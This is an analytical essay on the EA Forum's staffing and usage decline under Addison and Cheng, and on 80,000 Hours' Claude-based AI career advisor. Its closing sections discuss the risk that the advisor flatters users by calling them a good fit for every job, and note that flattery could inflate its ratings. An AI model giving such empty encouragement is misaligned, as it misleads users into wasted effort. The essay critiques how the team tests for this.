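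However, CEA has not published the model. It had more than 100 factors, and colleagues who tried to find fault with it did not all agree with the current version. Cheng hoped to publish more but doubted it was a good use of her time. She later compared her best post with a feature that read posts aloud. The post had received about 23 hours of readers' attention in total, while the feature got about 8 hours a day, which would be 14,600 hours over five years. This is a fair argument for building the feature, but it uses hours of attention as a proxy for good done, which is the step a sceptic would most want to examine.

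Cheng herself soon became less keen on engineering. By January 2025, when she was leading the Forum, it had only about one full-time engineer, one full-time content person, part of a designer's time, and about one more full-time post shared by her and Addison. This was close to what Sempere had recommended, but Cheng's reason was different, as she wanted the team to pay more attention to the community and less to the software. She also thought the team was probably now too small.

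### Why fewer people used the Forum

Use of the Forum fell from early 2023 until late 2024. The decline began slightly before Addison took charge and continued for nearly all of his time in the role. Monthly logged-in users dropped 35%, from about 5,500 in November 2022 to about 3,600 two years later.

Part of the decline was the end of a spike. Publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought in new readers in the second half of 2022, and then FTX collapsed and many people wanted to talk about it. A commenter on CEA's published figures noted that by the middle of 2023, hours of engagement were back to roughly their April 2022 level. Cheng accepted that one could see the decline as a correction. But interest in a scandal should fade within months, and the number of users was still falling in the autumn of 2024.

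The movement itself was also attracting less interest. One of Cheng's readers compared the Forum with EA Global, CEA's main conference series, where applications had fallen by 42% between 2022 and 2024. Since the two declines were similar and happened at the same time, the Forum team was probably not the only cause of its own. Cheng replied that the comparison was imperfect, because the events team had deliberately cut its spending when money became short, and that as far as she knew, traffic to 80,000 Hours had not declined. Another commenter made the good point that 80,000 Hours reaches many people with no tie to EA, so a loss of enthusiasm among committed members would affect its traffic last.

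The team's own decisions are harder to assess. The most visible one came in February 2023, shortly before Addison took over. *"Community" posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more* (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023) announced a test that moved posts about the movement from the main list to a section lower on the front page. These posts drew so many votes that they were crowding out the others. Of 45 people who answered a survey about the change, 73% rated it positively.

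It is unclear whether this change caused the decline, despite the timing. If it had driven people away, posts about the movement would probably have lost far more readers than other posts. In March, however, *Design changes and the community section* reported no significant fall in engagement with them relative to other posts, and they still received 40% of reading time in the first half of 2023. By July, Vaintrob did think that the section had probably reduced their readership, and worried that discouraging their authors might have hurt the whole site. Quieter news could also explain the decline, and the team had no way to test the two explanations separately.

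Cheng's own criticism was broader. The team had hired mostly product and engineering staff around late 2022, almost always had just one person on content, and moderated very lightly. She thought this had made sense while the movement was growing by itself, but that afterwards the Forum needed people to recruit good authors and start good discussions. For most of her time on the team, she had believed that outside events explained nearly all the changes in Forum use. She changed her mind partly because a colleague persuaded her that post quality was now the bottleneck, and partly because blaming outside events seemed like the "easy way out".

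That second reason isn't evidence about the cause, though it is an admirable one for a manager to act on. Users also disagreed about what was wrong. Some found the Forum too solemn and its standards intimidating, while others feared that a more relaxed tone would drive away serious writers. One disliked organisations that posted an announcement and then left. Another said that moral outrage had made it uncomfortable to post at all.

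The spike and the movement's loss of momentum probably explain most of the decline, and Addison could have done little about either. But he could have moved staff from software to content sooner. In July 2023 he was trying to hire a second content specialist to take over most of Vaintrob's work, so he saw that the role mattered. The large shift of effort to content came only after Cheng began running the Forum in the autumn of 2024. Use then levelled off, according to *EA Forum update (June 2025)*. That fits Cheng's explanation, but it would also fit a movement that had stopped shrinking.

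## Leaving CEA and building an AI career advisor

Addison stopped running the Forum day to day some months before he left CEA. Cheng replaced him as interim project lead, but it isn't clear exactly when. In January 2025 she dated the change to late August 2024, but in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* she gave October. Addison wrote in *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum* that he had stepped aside "6 months ago". He published it after 4 March 2025 and probably before 16 May, when Cheng listed the Online Team without him. That puts the change between early September and mid-November, which fits October better than August. Most likely Cheng started the work in August and received the title in October.

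Addison kept some of his duties at first. In *Announcing my departure from CEA and sharing some notes*, Vaintrob (2024) still listed him on the Forum team that October and said he was running moderation. He also remained head of the Online Team.

Addison gave two reasons for leaving. CEA was reorganising, and the Online Team would shrink to the people Cheng already managed. This explains the timing, since it left little for a separate head of the team to do. Cheng had also done so well that, in his words, "for the first time, I no longer felt irreplaceable". Addison does not say whether CEA offered him another job.

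He worried about what he could do next. For years his main asset had been his knowledge of the Forum, which he called "hardly a transferable skill". This was too modest, because he had also learned to program, manage engineers and build things for people in EA, and he would use all of these skills again. He stayed on as a contractor, helping with tasks such as sending the Forum's weekly digest. Cheng took over as head moderator, but Addison remained a moderator as of late 2026.

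### The Forum under Cheng

Cheng first asked whether CEA should be working on the Forum at all. In January 2025 she answered that EA needed both to grow and to keep improving its ideas, and that a central place online would help with both. Such a place creates common knowledge, because people read the same arguments and know that others have read them too, which is hard to achieve through local meetups. In the 2022 EA Survey, 36% of highly engaged respondents named the online community as important in getting them involved, although that community includes more than the Forum.

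She was less sure that the EA Forum was the right place. If the Forum, the EA subreddit and EA Twitter had all started with no users, she would not have been confident choosing the Forum. Her case depended on its existing users, because improving an established community is easier than building a new one.

This explains why she wanted staff to act "more as community builders than as a tech team". They spent more time with strong contributors, ran events and writing workshops, and promoted good posts on other sites. They put off work on site speed, the wiki, a mobile app and personalised job recommendations. Addison later worked on something close to those recommendations at 80,000 Hours.

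Cheng also let her colleagues work on whatever they thought most useful, whether or not it involved the Forum, and the Forum's share of their time fell. These are her estimates:

| Date | Staff time on the Forum (FTE) |
|---|---|
| Before the cuts | About 5 |
| January 2025 | 3.5 |
| May 2025 | 3 |
| June 2025 | 2.5 |
| Late 2025 | About 2 |
| July 2026 | A little over 1.5 |

In May 2025 the team discussed how to cut the Forum's costs further. *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* (Cheng, 2025) considered three changes: stop building new features, turn the site into a bulletin board for organisations, or close it and send everyone to Reddit. Cheng thought the first was plausible and the other two very unlikely, since they would save about three salaries but risk losing a community that CEA might never be able to rebuild. A commenter added that for twenty years there had always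 been one or two websites where isolated people with these interests could find each other and get feedback on their ideas, and that some of them had become researchers. The commenter saw no better site for this than the Forum.

Vasco Grilo, another Forum user, divided the cost of the Forum's staff by the 240 hours a day that people spent on the site, and got $6.17 an hour. Grilo suspected that people would use the Forum much less if they had to pay that much, and concluded that CEA should spend less on it.

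Will Aldred replied that the Forum exists to help its readers do more good for others, so what they would pay for it themselves is a poor guide to its value. Aldred estimated having done at least $1 million worth of good in four years, credited the Forum with a fifth of it, and divided by 500 hours of reading to get $400 an hour. The $1 million rested on what Aldred called an "arrogant assumption" of having an impact within a factor of ten of a prominent EA's. That figure could easily be ten times too high, but even $40 an hour would be well above the cost. But Aldred pointed out that these are averages, and a decision about cuts depends on what the last dollar achieves.

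CEA's leaders made the cuts for a different reason. Their strategy for 2025 and 2026 favoured growth, and Cheng's plan for a better community did not fit it well. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, she described mixed feelings about the result. Her team met all its growth goals for 2025, and the EA Newsletter passed 60,000 subscribers for the first time, but she felt her own work had come uncomfortably close to chasing numbers for their own sake. She would have preferred a smaller, healthier Forum to a larger one that resembled the rest of the internet. For example, she wanted to copy a LessWrong feature for rejecting weak contributions, which would reduce the number of people posting in the short run.

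Use of the Forum held steady in 2025, although staff time on it fell by about 40% between January and the end of the year. This is evidence against the view that the larger team had been keeping users on the site. It is only limited reassurance about the cuts, because Cheng mainly feared a tipping point, where the best contributors leave and others follow, and monthly figures might give little warning of that.

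In 2026 the team mostly stopped pursuing growth and worked on a new direction for the Forum and on replacing its code. Cheng left that summer to become a product engineer at 80,000 Hours, where she joined Addison on the AI advisor.

### What makes someone good at EA work

Shortly before leaving CEA, Addison (2025) published a draft, *EA Core Skillset*, which claimed that a set of traits predicts success in EA at least about as well as raw intelligence does and is much easier to learn. People with the skillset are highly altruistic and would rather find out the truth than be proved right. They know a good deal outside their own specialty, can explain EA's main ideas, and have a network and a reputation in the community.

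Addison did not try to justify the claim and said he only partly endorsed it. Many people he had described it to were unconvinced, including some he thought had the skillset themselves.

In June 2025 a reader, Tristan D, objected that most of these traits would help in any field. Addison agreed and clarified his point. He said good writers are more likely than other people to be good at maths, but mainly because intelligence helps with both. So a list of useful traits that tend to occur together may just describe intelligent people. It becomes interesting if the traits correlate more strongly with each other than with intelligence, and also predict success. He warned that such clusters "are rare, and usually wrong".

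Suppose, as an invented example, that intelligence has a correlation of 0.6 both with thinking in probabilities and with knowing a lot about fish welfare (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). If intelligence is all that connects the two traits, the correlation between them should be about 0.36, which is 0.6 times 0.6. If it is 0.7, something else must connect them, and an employer who notices one trait learns something about the other that an intelligence test would not have shown. Addison's condition is stricter than necessary. A correlation of 0.5 would fail it because 0.5 is lower than 0.6, but it would still be higher than the 0.36 that intelligence explains.

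When another reader asked about this in January 2026, Addison suggested several explanations. Any clever person might pick up these traits after spending time around EA, or the traits might reflect a general competence at intellectual work that would help just as much in biotech. He found neither possibility very exciting and was more interested in the idea that something ties the traits together in EA specifically. An employer could then take fluency about fish welfare, combined with a habit of using probabilities, as a sign that a candidate would understand the organisation's strategy and be unusually cooperative. If people could also learn whatever ties the traits together, that would be a reason to get excited about EA courses or the EA Forum.

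He wrote that relying too much on shared traits as a sign of cooperativeness "has caused more than one problem", though he still thought it part of what makes EA powerful. He gave no examples, but FTX is an obvious candidate, since its founder spoke the movement's language and many people in EA trusted him. The risk also grows as the signs become better known, because people who want the community's money or trust have a reason to imitate them, and learning to talk in probabilities is much easier than becoming trustworthy.

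The claim that the list predicts success is partly circular, because one of the traits, having a network and a reputation in EA, is part of what success there consists of. A fair test would leave that trait out, measure the others before people started work, and see whether they predicted anything that intelligence did not. Nobody in the discussion offered such data.

Holly Elmore, who favours building a mass movement for AI safety, accepted the description but regretted that it was true. She thought EA had come to more or less require all of these traits, which cut it off from the wider world and from kinds of work that did not suit its habits. Addison had partly anticipated this objection, acknowledging that people could have the skillset without accepting all of EA's ideas, but he said he wasn't sure how to define it without them.

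### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had recently narrowed its focus when Addison joined. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had still published advice about many others. In 2025 it announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on making the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. 80,000 Hours thought AI companies could plausibly build it by 2030, and that there was limited time to influence it before governments settled on laws and norms.

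The existing articles on other problems would stay online, but 80,000 Hours would write very few new ones. The job board would still list jobs unrelated to AI, with a higher bar for including them. Staff would ask how much any new project helped AI go better, so they could still work on pandemics or nuclear weapons where AI makes those risks worse.

One critic, Rocky, found the new direction valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under another name. Rocky argued that the existing site had built up thirteen years of refinement and trust, and that newer projects could not quickly replace it as a way into other causes. A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the main question was how to use the staff and website they already had. The staff member added that if they believed AI was so urgent, a website that did not reflect this would mislead readers.

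Both arguments have some force. An organisation should not hide its real view of the world's problems, but it could state that view clearly and still maintain good advice for people who disagree. The staff member hoped the old content would provide that advice, but it will become less useful as it ages, and 80,000 Hours planned little or no new research into careers outside AI.

### The AI advisor

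Addison was sceptical when he first heard the idea of an AI career advisor, before he joined 80,000 Hours. He changed his mind as the models improved. By May 2026, the 80,000 Hours job advert *Open position* listed AI products such as "our AdvisorBot" among the organisation's career services, with the job board and headhunting. Addison used a similar name on AI Tinkerers' *Hackathon Portal*, where he described "my experimental advisorbot system".

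*AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AI career advisor to Forum readers on 3 September. Addison wrote the post and credited the work to a team that also included Luca De Leo, Cheng and Huon Porteous, the director of career services.

Anyone can use the AI advisor for free without applying, but a call with a human advisor requires an application. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, the human advisors look for applicants who already know the basic ideas and are interested in the organization's priority problems, "especially mitigating risks from AI". Applicants usually hear back within about two weeks. One user whom 80,000 Hours had turned down for a call was grateful to have the AI version instead.

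The advisor is a chatbot that runs on Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic. The team added job board search, a career quiz, and a memory that saves users from starting again in each conversation. The advisor also sends emails, for example about application deadlines. Addison values these emails because he dislikes thinking about his own career. He was "shocked" to learn from user interviews that some people enjoy doing so.

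The team did not fine-tune the model, which would mean training it further on examples of good career advice. Anthropic doesn't allow this for Fable. Developers can fine-tune models whose weights are public, but Addison thinks an unmodified leading model gives better answers to open-ended career questions.

He also chose not to build a retrieval system for 80,000 Hours' articles, which would usually find passages related to a user's question and give them to the model before it answers. Addison found that Claude had already learned the material in training. The advisor has instructions to search when details or recent information matter.

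This is simpler to build and maintain, but it relies on the model to detect when its information is out of date. Most of what 80,000 Hours published before 2025 dates from when it covered many causes more evenly, so the model's information may differ from the organisation's current views. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Personalised career advice* described the advisor as "trained on our research". That is true only in that Anthropic's training data included the articles, and many readers would have thought 80,000 Hours had trained the model. The phrase was gone from the advice page by September.

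### Honest advice and happy users

Anyone can ask Claude for career advice directly, so Addison had to explain why people should use his version. He admitted that Claude's own website was "a high bar to compete against", and that some people would do better with an assistant they had already personalised. He thought his team's biggest advantage was its effort to stop the advisor from telling everyone they were a great fit for every job.

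The team tests for this with scenarios about what it calls "the rationally pessimistic user", who suggests, correctly, that a job is currently too much of a stretch for them. The advisor should take the doubt seriously and not offer empty encouragement.

This is worth testing, because false encouragement can lead someone to spend months on failed applications. But an advisor that agreed with every discouraged user would also pass. The team would need a second set of scenarios, in which capable people underrate themselves, to check that the advisor was judging users' chances and not just agreeing with them. Addison does not mention such a set, and he gives no results for the one he describes.

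Addison does report that users rated the advisor 6.0 out of 7 on average, from 911 responses. The rating request appears after the advisor's fourth message, so the average excludes anyone who left sooner. If another 500 people had left by then and would have given it a 3, including them would lower the average to about 4.9. Addison does not report how many people left early, and the number could be much smaller or larger than 500.

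Even a perfect sample of users would have rated the advisor very early, before most of them could have acted on its advice. People also tend to like encouragement, so a more flattering advisor might score higher, which makes the rating a poor check on the quality Addison considers most important. For its human advisors, 80,000 Hours reports that 76% of the people they advised said they had changed their plans to something with more impact. That figure also depends on people's own judgement, but a similar one for the AI advisor would be more informative than a rating after four messages.

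Addison said he had seen the advisor write things that were "poorly calibrated", meaning that its confidence did not match how likely it was to be right. If a well-calibrated advisor tells ten people that they each have a 70% chance of getting an interview, about seven of them should get one. Addison called the advisor experimental and recommended discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor. This is good advice, though the people who most need a free advisor may have the fewest friends or mentors to ask.

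### Does it steer people towards AI safety?

Addison said the answer depends on what the user asks. In his experience, someone who wants a job in animal welfare will get help finding one, while someone who asks which cause to prioritise will hear about AI safety as part of a discussion.

This seems reasonable behaviour for an organisation with strong views, but he was reporting his own experience, not a systematic test. Most users probably fall between his two examples, with a degree and a vague wish to be useful. The sample conversation on 80,000 Hours' advice page features such a person, a biology graduate who wants to do research that matters. The advisor suggests biosecurity, and asks which problems the graduate cares about only after the graduate questions whether biosecurity is the only option. 80,000 Hours may have written the conversation for the page, but the sample presumably shows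 the sort of advice the organisation wants to give.

The services connected to the advisor also favour AI. The advisor searches a job board that sets a higher bar for jobs in other fields, so even a neutral search would tend to turn up more AI jobs. Users can also choose to share what they tell it with 80,000 Hours' headhunters. 80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Product Specialist*, another job advert, described the headhunting service as helping organisations that work on the transition to advanced AI, and put its database at more than 16,000 candidates. So an animal welfare campaigner probably has less to gain from sharing a detailed profile than a machine learning engineer does.

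80,000 Hours also wants those profiles for its own headhunting. In August 2026 it called the breadth and quality of its candidate data the biggest constraint on that work. About half the people who eventually got the jobs it was trying to fill had never been in its database. In his announcement, Addison argued several times for sharing the profiles, saying that headhunters can match a detailed account of someone's goals to a job much more easily than a LinkedIn profile.
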